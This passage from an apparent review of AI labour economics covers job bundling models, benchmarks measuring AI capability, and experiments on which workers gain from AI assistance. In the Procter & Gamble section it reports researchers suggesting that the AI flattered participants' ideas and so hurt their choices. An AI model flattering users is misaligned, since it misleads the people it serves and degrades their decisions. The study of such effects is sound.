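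(sum of skills) × (hours on tasks + hours handing work to the next person).

A job that covers many tasks wastes some of the worker's skill. A professor, for example, earns a professor's wage even while wiping the board. But finding a cheaper person to wipe it in the middle of a lecture, and telling them what to leave up, would cost more than it saved. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that such coordination costs often limit specialisation more than the size of the market does. Deming's workers faced the same kind of limit because they lost part of everything they traded.

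In an example from Demirer and colleagues, three tasks require skills of 3, 1 and 2 and take 1, 2 and 2 hours. If hand-offs took no time, three specialists would be cheapest, at a cost of 9. If the hand-off after the first task takes three hours and the one after the second takes half an hour, three specialists cost 18.5. Combining the first two tasks into one job is then slightly cheaper, at 18. The table adds an AI that does the first task, so that a person only has to check it. Each row keeps the changes from the row above.

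| | Three specialists | First two tasks in one job |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 18.5 | **18.0** |
| Checking the first task needs a skill of 1, down from 3 | **10.5** | 11.0 |
| Checking takes 0.2 hours, down from 1 | 9.7 | **9.4** |
| The first hand-off takes 2 hours, down from 3 | **8.7** | 9.4 |

The cheapest arrangement changes in every row. When the first task needs less skill, the firm splits the job, because a low-paid person can spend the three hours handing it over. When checking gets faster, the broad job saves more money, because every hour in it is paid at the wage for both skills. When the hand-off gets shorter, splitting is cheapest again. Demirer and colleagues therefore make no general prediction about whether AI will make jobs broader or narrower. That depends on how much skill, working time and hand-off time AI saves.

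### Weak and strong bundles

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, study how much it costs to take a task out of a job. In their model, a job has two tasks, and the AI can either help a person with one of them or do it alone and leave the person with the other. A bundle is weak if separating the tasks costs little. The AI then takes over one task, the job narrows, and workers lose out if customers don't buy much more as the price falls. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks costs too much, so the AI makes the worker better at the whole job.

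In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano names three things that make a bundle of tasks strong, one of which is that nobody can tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. Suppose a firm gets 100 calls that each take an agent six minutes, and it sends every call to an AI first. If 40 of them turn out to need a person, agents save time only if catching up on each of those calls takes less than nine minutes. If 80 need a person, catching up must take less than a minute and a half. A manager at a Chinese customer-service firm that has used its own AI model for two years told one of Garicano's co-authors that switching back and forth between the AI and agents would cost too much.

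Tasks also belong together when doing one makes a person better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. Splitting tasks can also make it hard to tell who caused a bad result. If an AI drafts a document and a person signs it, banks and regulators still want someone they can hold responsible.

Garicano's examples fit this account but are a weak test of it. Travel agents lost bookings, which were easy to separate from the rest of their work, and their employment is more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000. The agents who remain plan complicated trips, and average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025, though some of that rise could be because the worst-paid agents left. The US government expects the number of accountants to grow by 5 percent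 through 2034 and the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6 percent. This is consistent with accountants having the stronger bundle, but it is easier to call a bundle strong after the job has survived. At a talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano said there is little good research on which bundles will last.

A strong bundle may also weaken if AI makes coordination easier, for example by writing the notes that one worker passes to the next. Firms can then separate tasks that used to belong together. Garicano considers this a greater threat to workers than automation, because it could leave them with "shells of jobs" that many more people could do.

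### When the tool needs the worker's context

Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, asks how the market sets the boundaries of jobs. He ranks tasks by the expertise they need. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an employer who adds easier tasks to the job pays that same wage for them. But if the easier tasks go to another worker, that worker has to reconstruct what the first one knew.

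Whether automation narrows or widens a job depends on how the machine fits into the work. If its inputs and outputs have a standard form, anyone can take over the work from the machine, and the job splits. Suppose the AI turns a client's form into a standard research summary. Ana's firm could have one assistant run the AI for every adviser and leave Ana with only the advice. But if the AI gives good results only when the user knows what the client said about a divorce or a sick parent, Ana should run it herself. She might then also take on preparation that a junior colleague used to do. Gans derives this widening for jobs in the middle of the expertise ranking, and only for changes too small to alter the number of different jobs.

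AI can also shift the boundaries between jobs without automating anything, by helping one worker understand what another has done. In Gans's model, such gradual changes noticeably alter what people do, but firms save very little by adjusting the boundaries. A firm that is slow to redraw its jobs may therefore lose little until a standard interface or a change in the number of jobs makes a larger reorganisation worthwhile.

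Gans finds that keeping tasks together in a strong bundle can preserve the senior job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. If Ana runs the AI herself, the junior colleague who did her research may have nothing left to do.

A hospital whose AI starts to read scans faces a similar choice. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a radiologist who used to read images and consult with other doctors, while a technical specialist monitored the software. The hospital could combine consultation and monitoring in one role or keep a specialist for each. The combined role favours people who are fairly good at both tasks, while separate roles favour people who are very good at one. The choice therefore affects who gains and how pay changes, and a study that assumed the old job boundaries would miss this.

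### When firms don't know what workers mind doing

All of these models assume a firm knows what it costs to have a person do each task. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) relaxes this assumption. In its model, the firm knows how productive its workers are at two tasks, but not how burdensome each worker finds them. It can't overload people, and a worker who doesn't mind a task has a reason to pretend she does. The firm does best by letting workers choose from a menu of workloads and then swap some of one task for the other at set rates.

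If the firm is only slightly unsure about its workers' preferences, the two tasks are substitutes. Giving some of task A to a machine leaves people with more capacity for task B, so B becomes easier to get done and the firm gains less from its workers. If the firm is very unsure, the tasks can become complements. To get workers to reveal their preferences, the firm may have to give a worker more of B when it gives her more of A. Moving A to a machine can then make B harder to get done and increase what the firm gains from its workers.

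The basic model has one employer and fixed wages, though the main results hold when several firms compete for workers. Nobody has measured how unsure real firms are, so it isn't clear how often the reversal happens. But because it can happen, a firm can't work out what automating a task will save just by comparing the machine's cost with the worker's.

### How long a bottleneck protects a worker

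In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will spend their whole day on the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive (Fortune, 2026). One objection is that this helps workers only if customers want much more of what they make and AI can't do the last 10 percent too.

How many workers a firm needs depends on how much sales rise when the price falls. Suppose AI costs nothing, each worker produces ten times as much, and the price falls to a tenth. If a 1 percent lower price raises sales by only about 0.5 percent, total sales roughly triple and the firm needs about a third of its workers. If it raises sales by about 1.5 percent, sales grow 32-fold and the firm needs three times as many workers. Focus can also raise sales, because a better service may attract people who didn't use it before. But Hugo's example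 assumes this demand, because customers pay in full for every improvement he makes.

The other condition is about what AI can do. *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) shows in a model of the whole economy that automating some steps of a task raises demand for people at the remaining steps, while automating all of them lowers it. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) similarly argues that the value of people's work grows with the economy while they are a bottleneck, but that once machines can do everything, an hour of work is worth only as much as the computing it saves.

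One reply is that the last task is harder to automate than it looks, because the worker can now spend all day on it. Suppose Hugo's machines become free and their quality rises above 1. The firm should then automate three of his tasks. He achieves a quality of 4 on the fourth, so even a machine twice as good as he used to be can't replace him on it.

But his pay is a poor guide to how long this will last. The most the firm would pay Hugo is the difference between its revenue with him and its revenue from machines alone. If the machines are free, that difference is £300 a day when their quality is 1, £1,600 when it is 2 and £2,700 when it is 3, but it falls to zero when their quality reaches 4. (The amounts are unrealistically large because the price never falls, however good the reports become.) Hugo's value to the firm would therefore rise for most of the time that the machines were catching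 up with him. Gans also warns that the effect on wages becomes hard to predict once full automation is a credible option.

Another reply is that a person may have to stay even when the AI is good enough. Garicano gives the example of radiologists. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to displace them, but they are now among the best-paid doctors. Their job also includes talking to patients, consulting surgeons and deciding hard cases. But West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, objects that the law forbids patients to replace a human radiologist with AI. If so, the radiologists' record is weak evidence of how strong a bundle would be without legal protection, and most jobs that AI might change have no such law.

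## How the skills of people and AI systems are measured

Every calculation so far has started from known numbers, such as the 60 minutes Ana takes to research a case, the 65 percent success rate of Farah's AI and the quality of 1 for Hugo's machines. A real firm has to estimate what the job requires, what the AI can do and what each worker can do, which is usually the hardest of the three to measure.

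### What O\*NET records

Most research on AI and work takes its job descriptions from O\*NET, a database of several hundred occupations. For each occupation, it lists the tasks people do, along with each task's importance and frequency. It also lists the skills, knowledge and abilities the occupation requires, and rates the importance and required level of each.

These ratings are averages for an occupation. O\*NET has one entry for personal financial advisers, so it can't distinguish Ana from Ben, or a firm that mostly sells advice from one that mostly sells research. It also doesn't record how many hours a task takes, and importance ratings are no substitute. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of employees in which computer use took the most time, at 15.7 hours a week, but was only moderately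 important. Checking ranked higher in importance and took 10.2 hours.

Prunty and colleagues also point out that O\*NET's list of skills covers those that distinguish one adult from another but leaves out those that nearly all adults have, such as keeping track of an object after it goes out of sight. An employer can assume that a person has these basic skills, but not that an AI does.

### How exposure scores are built

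Exposure scores add a judgment about AI to O\*NET's task lists. Eloundou and colleagues (2024), in *GPTs are GPTs*, had human annotators and GPT-4 label the tasks. In one version of their measure, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time a person needs to do it equally well. It scores 0.5 if that would take extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is then a weighted sum,

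*E* = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub>*e*<sub>i</sub>,

where *e*<sub>i</sub> is the score of task *i* and the weights *w*<sub>i</sub> add up to 1.

Suppose a typical adviser needs 45 minutes for research, and the AI reduces this to 20 minutes of supervision. Research scores 1 and advice scores 0, so with equal weights every adviser has an exposure of 0.5. The time that a particular adviser saves is

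Σ<sub>i</sub> max(0, *t*<sub>i</sub> − *v*<sub>i</sub>),

where *t*<sub>i</sub> is her own time on the task and *v*<sub>i</sub> is the time she would spend supervising the AI. Ana saves 40 minutes, Ben saves 10, and a colleague who could do the research in 20 minutes saves nothing. Nothing in *E* corresponds to *t*<sub>i</sub>. By the annotators' own test, research would even count as exposed for Ana, whose time falls by two thirds, but not for Ben, whose time falls by one third.

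Exposure scores are better suited to comparing occupations. Even for that use, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that the scores measure what is technically feasible and leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether firms adopt AI. Prunty and colleagues add that people are poor judges of what an unfamiliar AI can do, and that their judgments go out of date with each new model. They prefer to ask workers about the work and test the AI separately.

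### Scoring AI systems and work on the same dimensions

Prunty and colleagues needed a list of mental capabilities that applies to both people and AI systems. They started with 18, including planning, language and factual memory, and assembled 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models rated each question from 0 to 5 on how much of each capability it requires. The researchers dropped two capabilities for which the two models' ratings disagreed. They grouped the other 16 into eight because hard questions tend to require several at once.

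They compare the method to measuring a high jumper. Knowing that she clears 85 percent of her jumps means little without the height of the bar. If a system has level *c*<sub>k</sub> on capability *k*, and question *j* demands *d*<sub>jk</sub>, its margin is

*m*<sub>jk</sub> = *c*<sub>k</sub> − *d*<sub>jk</sub>.

The chance of a correct answer rises with the margins and depends most on the smallest ones. The researchers infer the levels from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

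The researchers profiled six AI systems, of which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest. The average level was 5.6 for factual memory and 4.0 for language, but only 2.0 for planning and 0.3 for keeping track of objects. The scale is logarithmic, so one extra point means about 2.7 times the capability. In a test on 20 simulated systems, the method recovered the shape of their profiles well. However, the simulation used the same assumptions as the method, so the test doesn't show that real systems fit those assumptions.

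For the work, 410 employees chose the five most important of 18 activities in their jobs. They picked five capabilities for each activity and divided 100 points among them. A system's suitability *S* for an activity is

log *S* = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub>*c*<sub>k</sub>,

where *w*<sub>k</sub> is the capability's share of the points. An activity that depends equally on factual memory and planning would give the average system a score of (5.6 + 2.0)/2 = 3.8. If bad planning would ruin the work whatever the system knows, 2.0 would be a fairer score. The formula has a setting for this, but the user has to choose it.

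Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest for all 18 activities. Employees gave heavy weight to planning, memory and language for nearly every activity, so the scores are more useful for choosing an AI than for choosing its tasks. The scores also reflect how much a capability matters to the work, not how much of it the work requires. Arithmetic is essential to both a cashier and an actuary, but a system that could do the cashier's sums might fail at the actuary's. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the scores only for deciding what to try out first. They propose profiling people in the same way but have not yet done so.

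### Benchmarks made of real work

Another approach is to give an AI real work and compare the result with a professional's. OpenAI's GDPval does this with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Arora reports in *GDPVAL* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a "win rate" of 70.9 percent against professionals, including ties, in December 2025.

The same model scored only 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the AI succeeds if a majority think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

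*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported a best result of 2.5 percent in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In Scale Labs' latest ranking, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 21.25 percent (51 of 240 projects), and GPT-6 Astra has 20.83 percent (50 projects).

Some of the increase came from a more favourable test setup. The July tests raised the computing budget per project from the original $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and added a second agent that criticised the first agent's work until it improved.

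Projects that took people longer were no harder for the AI, which is the most useful finding for dividing work. Current models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Ana therefore can't use her own effort to predict what the AI will get wrong.

Neither benchmark covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could replace a profession. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require direct contact with a client, so it leaves out half of Ana's job.

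Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses OpenAI's tasks but compares models only with one another, not with people. The top three models are Claude Opus 5.5 (1,866), Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1,857) and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (1,856), each with a margin of error of about 26. A firm could use this ranking to shortlist models, but not to decide whether any of them should do a task instead of its staff.

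### Right once and right every time

Benchmark scores are usually averages over single attempts, but a worker who wants to stop checking an AI's answers needs to know how often it is right on every attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four similar versions, and each model answered every question six times.

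If a model is right on *c* of its six tries, the chance that four tries picked from the six are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things from *n*. A model that is right on five tries out of six scores 83 percent on a single try but only 5/15, or 33 percent, on four. Multiplying this chance across the four versions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

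| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

If its errors were random, Claude Opus 5.5 would get all 16 right only 23 percent of the time (0.912<sup>16</sup>). It does better because its errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall from 100 percent came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes. A worker could learn which questions her AI always gets wrong and answer those herself, but she has to check every answer to the questions it gets right only sometimes.

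Even the consistent errors are hard to learn, because they don't follow neat categories. When one of the 12 best models failed one of the four versions in a family, it usually got the other three right on every try. A worker who saw a model miscount the mugs in one picture would be wrong to conclude that it can't count mugs.

Broad categories still matter. People were most accurate on questions about images (84 percent) and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76 percent). The models scored 83 percent on images and 98 percent on mathematics and rule-following. People answered a larger set of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable, but that order suggests that people have a comparative advantage with images. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday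 use.

A model's profile also depends on its settings. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its chance of getting all 16 answers right fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on images. A firm that tests a model at one setting and uses it at a cheaper one may rely on the wrong profile.

### Why people are harder to measure

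A person would need 326 hours to answer Prunty and colleagues' full set of questions at one minute each. People also get tired and remember questions they have already seen, so testing someone repeatedly is not like running a model six times. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer the original question in each family once, so nobody knows how often one person would get all 16 answers right.

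Most firms rely instead on records of past work, which cover only the work that people took on. Suppose four advisers would need 20, 30, 60 and 90 minutes to research a pension transfer. The two slower ones avoid these cases, so the firm's records show an average of 25 minutes. An AI that needs 35 minutes of supervision per case would save the two slower advisers 25 and 55 minutes, and they might start taking on work they now turn down. Compared with the recorded average, however, the AI looks useless. Economists who estimate skills from wages and job choices have to correct for the same kind of selection.

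Output records also combine several abilities. Ana and Ben both average 90 minutes per case, but the firm can't tell from that average how each of them divides the time between the two tasks. It could separate the tasks if some cases needed twice as much research. If Ana took 150 minutes on those cases and Ben took 120, the extra research must have taken her 60 minutes and him 30. But this works only if someone other than Ana and Ben assigns the cases. If Ana accepts the longer cases only when the research looks easy, the firm will overestimate her speed at research.

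Using AI makes the records even less informative. Once Ana delegates all her research to AI, the firm gets no new evidence of how well she does it alone.

### How one wrong estimate reverses the division

Misjudging one ability can change who should do a different task. If only Ana has the AI, hand-offs take no time and clients are waiting for advice, Ben should do Ana's research, because the firm then loses half an advice session instead of the two thirds it would lose if she did it herself.

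Suppose the firm thinks Ben needs 40 minutes for an advice session, when he really needs 60. It calculates that his 30 minutes of research take up three quarters of the time he needs for a session, so it gives the research to Ana and the AI. Although the firm has measured everyone's research correctly, it loses a sixth of an advice session on every case. It makes the same mistake whenever it estimates Ben's advice time at less than 45 minutes.

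How likely that is depends on how many sessions the firm times and which ones. If Ben's sessions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 minutes and the firm times four typical ones, the average will be below 45 minutes about 7 percent of the time. If it times 16, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. But if Ben picks clients with simple questions, and those sessions average 40 minutes, timing more of them will only make the firm more confident in an estimate that is too low.

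### How fast AI profiles go out of date

Kelly and colleagues finished writing their questions in late July 2026 and published their results in November. Their main ranking covers 18 models, 16 of which came out after the questions were finished. It includes none of the six systems that Prunty and colleagues profiled in August.

New models don't improve evenly across skills. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. The chance of getting all 16 answers right rose from 30.5 percent with Fable 5.1 to 62.4 percent with Fable 5.2 on images, but only from 81.5 to 83.3 percent on reasoning and language. A firm that had kept image work away from Fable 5.1 would have had to reconsider within two months, but it could have left its division of language work much the same.

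Job requirements change more slowly than AI systems do. Prunty and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the two separately, so that a firm can update the AI's profile without surveying its staff again. The firm could also keep a set of its own finished cases and test each new model on them.

People would still need to grade the results. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. When the judge graded Claude Opus 4.8, a model not used in the tuning, it accepted 18.8 percent of the projects, while people accepted 8.3 percent. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a firm could use such a judge to find out which model is better, but not whether that model is good enough to take over a task.

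## Who gains from AI help in experiments

A firm's records are a poor guide to who gains from AI, because workers choose which cases to take and when to delegate. Researchers avoid this problem by giving AI to some people at random and comparing their work with that of people who don't have it. If the models of delegation are right, AI should help most with tasks like Ana's research, where the worker is weak at the task, the AI is good at it and the worker can still do whatever the AI leaves to her.

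Most experiments test this only roughly, by sorting people on a single measure, such as a test score or years of experience, and comparing how much each group gains. Researchers often report these gains in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. If scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of 0.5 standard deviations means the average person with AI does better than 69 percent of people without it.

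### The studies that set the pattern

Four early studies gave rise to the view that AI helps weaker workers most. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals writing tasks and let some of them use ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who published the final version of their customer-service study in 2025, followed a company as it introduced an AI assistant for its support agents. Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a paper they first circulated in 2023, gave GPT-4 to consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Cui and colleagues combined three field experiments with an AI coding assistant. The table gives the results as summarised by Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*

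| Study | People | Average effect of AI | Effect by prior skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noy and Zhang | 444 college-educated professionals | Quality up 0.45 standard deviations, time down 0.83 | Larger gains for weaker writers |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour | 30–34% for novice or less skilled agents, little for the most experienced |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | 12.2% more tasks, 25.1% faster, quality up over 40% | 43% for the lower half, 17% for the upper half |
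| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers | 26% more tasks completed | Larger gains for less experienced developers |

Accounts of the BCG study differ on the size of the gains: Business Data Solutions' summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), gives 31 percent for the lower half and 11 percent for the upper half, rather than 43 and 17 percent. In both versions the lower half's percentage gain is more than two and a half times the upper half's, but percentages exaggerate the gains of people who start with low scores. If the lower half had scored 4 out of 10 without AI and the upper half 6, gains of 43 and 17 percent would be about 1.7 and 1.0 points.

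BCG Henderson Institute's *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* (2023) helps explain why the gap narrowed. When consultants used GPT-4 for a creative task, inventing a new product, about 90 percent of them improved and their scores converged. Those who did best submitted GPT-4's output without editing it. When the AI's answer is best left unedited, the worker's own skill hardly affects the result.

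The consultants also worked on a business problem that was beyond GPT-4's abilities. According to Business Data Solutions, 84.5 percent of those without AI got it right, compared with 60.0 and 70.6 percent in the two groups with AI. Answers written with AI were more coherent even when they were wrong. Most consultants could have solved this problem themselves, so they had little to gain from AI, and using it could lead them away from the correct answer.

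### When stronger workers gained more

Cruces and colleagues also review studies that found the opposite pattern. Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant for business advice. On average it had no clear effect on revenue or profit, but entrepreneurs who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. Roldan (2024) found that AI improved performance most among the more able students in a university debating competition.

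This may be because these tasks left more for the person to do. A support agent can often send a suggested reply almost unchanged. A shopkeeper has to choose a suggestion that suits her shop and carry it out, and a debater has to use the AI's arguments against an opponent. The weaker entrepreneurs may have chosen bad advice or carried out good advice badly, but we can't tell which from profits alone.

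The evidence conflicts on which software developers gain more from AI. Daniotti and colleagues (2026) used data on more than 160,000 developers and found that the gains went mainly to experienced ones, whereas Cui and colleagues found larger gains among the less experienced. Cui and colleagues' evidence is better on cause and effect because it comes from experiments. In Daniotti and colleagues' data, developers decided when to use AI, and the experienced ones may have picked more suitable tasks for it.

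### Technical and commercial staff at Procter & Gamble

Sorting people by overall skill can't distinguish Ana from Ben. A better test compares people with different strengths. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test, run at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. The 791 participating employees, who worked in either research and development or commercial jobs, spent a day developing ideas for their own business units, such as new products or packaging. They worked alone or in pairs with one person from each group, either with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in July). Expert evaluators scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

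| | Without AI | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Mixed pair | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

The scores are in standard deviations above the average for a person working alone without AI. AI raised individuals' scores by 0.37 and pairs' scores by 0.15. A larger gain for individuals would make sense if AI supplies expertise that one person lacks and a mixed pair already has. The evidence for this is weak, because the pairs' gain is not statistically significant and, given the published standard errors, the difference between the two gains could also be chance.

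The evidence that AI changed what people proposed is clearer. When staff worked alone without AI, research staff favoured technical ideas and commercial staff favoured market-oriented ones. This difference disappeared when they used AI. But the evaluators' quality scores didn't depend on how technical an idea was, so the shift towards the middle probably doesn't explain why the proposals improved.

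The researchers also compared employees who regularly develop new products with those who rarely do. AI raised scores by 0.43 in the first group and 0.32 in the second, a difference well within the margin of error. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes the less experienced group as performing "relatively poorly" without AI, but its own results put the two groups' unaided averages within 0.02 of each other, so there was no gap for AI to narrow. Pairs of less experienced employees scored only 0.02 higher than one working alone, while one working with AI scored 0.32 higher. For these employees, AI seems to have been more useful than an equally inexperienced colleague, although the estimate for pairs is very imprecise.

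Participants first came up with five ideas and then chose one to develop. AI improved the average idea, but it didn't make people better at choosing. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 percent for participants with AI and 20 percent for random picking. The researchers suggest this is because AI flatters people's ideas, or because people understand an idea less well when an AI helped write it. Many participants may not have asked the AI to help them choose, so we can't tell from this result how good it would have been at that.

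### Insiders and outsiders at a trading firm

Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, compared people whose usual work differed in how close it was to the assigned task. Their experiment took place at IG Group, a British online trading firm whose web analysts write investment articles for its website. The participants in 2024 were 12 web analysts, 26 marketing specialists and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists (Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*). Everyone planned an article and then wrote it, and a randomly chosen group had the firm's own AI tools.

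The scores below are out of 5. Those for planning without AI come from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

| | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

The marketing and technology specialists were equally weak at planning without AI. With it, both groups improved by more than a point and caught up with the web analysts, who improved by 0.3 points. As is usual, the weaker performers gained more.

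In writing, by contrast, the marketing specialists with AI did about as well as the web analysts, but the technology specialists scored about 3.4 with or without it. (Rand gives their score with AI as 3.42, while Harvard Business Review gives 3.38 with it and 3.42 without.) Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’*, attribute the technology specialists' result to their editing. In interviews, technology specialists described cutting the AI's marketing language because they preferred direct writing. They also removed calls to action and made articles too short to rank well in search engines.

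Harvard Business Review's explanation is instead that many of the technology specialists pasted in the AI's text without adapting it. If the AI's draft was mediocre, someone who knows marketing needed to improve it, but if the specialists' edits made it worse, they should have left it alone. A score for the unedited draft would help to settle which happened. Either way, the specialists lacked the knowledge to do the part that the AI left to them.

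This is the best evidence that gains depend on what the worker can do with the AI's output, but the groups were small. If half of the web analysts had AI, that half's average score comes from only six people.

The technology specialists may also have worked faster with AI. Across all participants, writing took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without, and planning took 23 minutes with AI and 63 without. If the firm had needed only a rough article, AI would have made its data scientists much more productive at writing one.

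In this experiment, AI reduced the differences between people more in planning than in writing. Celis and colleagues, in their main examples, give the decisions to the human and the execution to the AI. Planning and writing don't exactly match decisions and execution, because writing an article involves many small decisions about tone and emphasis. But a manager who assumed that planning was the human's part would have wrongly expected AI to reduce the differences more in writing.

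### Different levels of education

Studies inside firms miss much of the variation in skill, because employers hire people with similar qualifications for the same job. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina between September and November 2025. The less educated group had finished high school but less than half of a post-secondary degree, and the more educated group had finished more than half of one. Each participant read an email from a fictional boss, studied a report with a figure and a table, and wrote a reply that diagnosed a business problem and proposed a solution. About half of the participants, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that already had the report.

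| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | |

The scores are in standard deviations from the average of less educated people without AI. AI closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated people, a clear example of productivity compression. Less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it.

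Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, graded the replies and might have favored text written by AI. But two economics students gave similar scores when they graded a tenth of the replies without knowing who had used the assistant. About 13 percent of the group without AI seem to have used some anyway, so the true gains are probably larger than those in the table. A third of eligible participants dropped out, at similar rates with and without AI.

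The chat records show that both groups got a lot of help from the assistant, but more educated participants gave it more detailed instructions and organised the work better, which may explain why a small gap remained. Even so, people who relied heavily on the assistant scored well whether or not they put much effort into the task themselves. The assistant left so little for the person to do that most people could manage it, unlike the editing at IG Group.

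### Is a person with AI better than the AI alone?

A firm also needs to know whether the person should be involved at all. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

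The results depended heavily on which one that was.

| | Combination compared with person alone | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Person better alone | +0.46 | +0.46 |
| AI better alone | +0.74 | −0.54 |

(When the person is better alone, both columns make the same comparison.) People gained more from AI help when the AI was the stronger performer, as the models of delegation predict, but the two together then did worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent and the two together with 69 percent. When identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

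Measuring the loss against the higher of two scores, the person's or the AI's, makes it look slightly too large. Each score contains some error, and the higher one is more likely to have been raised by luck. If the person and the AI were equally good and each score had a typical error of 0.1 standard deviations, the higher score would be about 0.06 too high on average, which is too little to explain the whole loss of 0.23.

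A better explanation is how the experiments divided the work. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, the AI made a suggestion and the person made the final decision, so both did the same task. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate tasks in advance. Their four results averaged a gain of 0.22 over the better performer, but that is too few results to rule out chance. Combinations also did better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing between fixed options. Creative tasks usually have parts that a person and an AI can divide between them.

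Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier review for generative AI. They built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments, reads them and extracts the results. By late October 2026 it had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. The pattern was much the same. People did 0.53 standard deviations better with AI than alone, but the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. People again gained more where the AI was the stronger performer.

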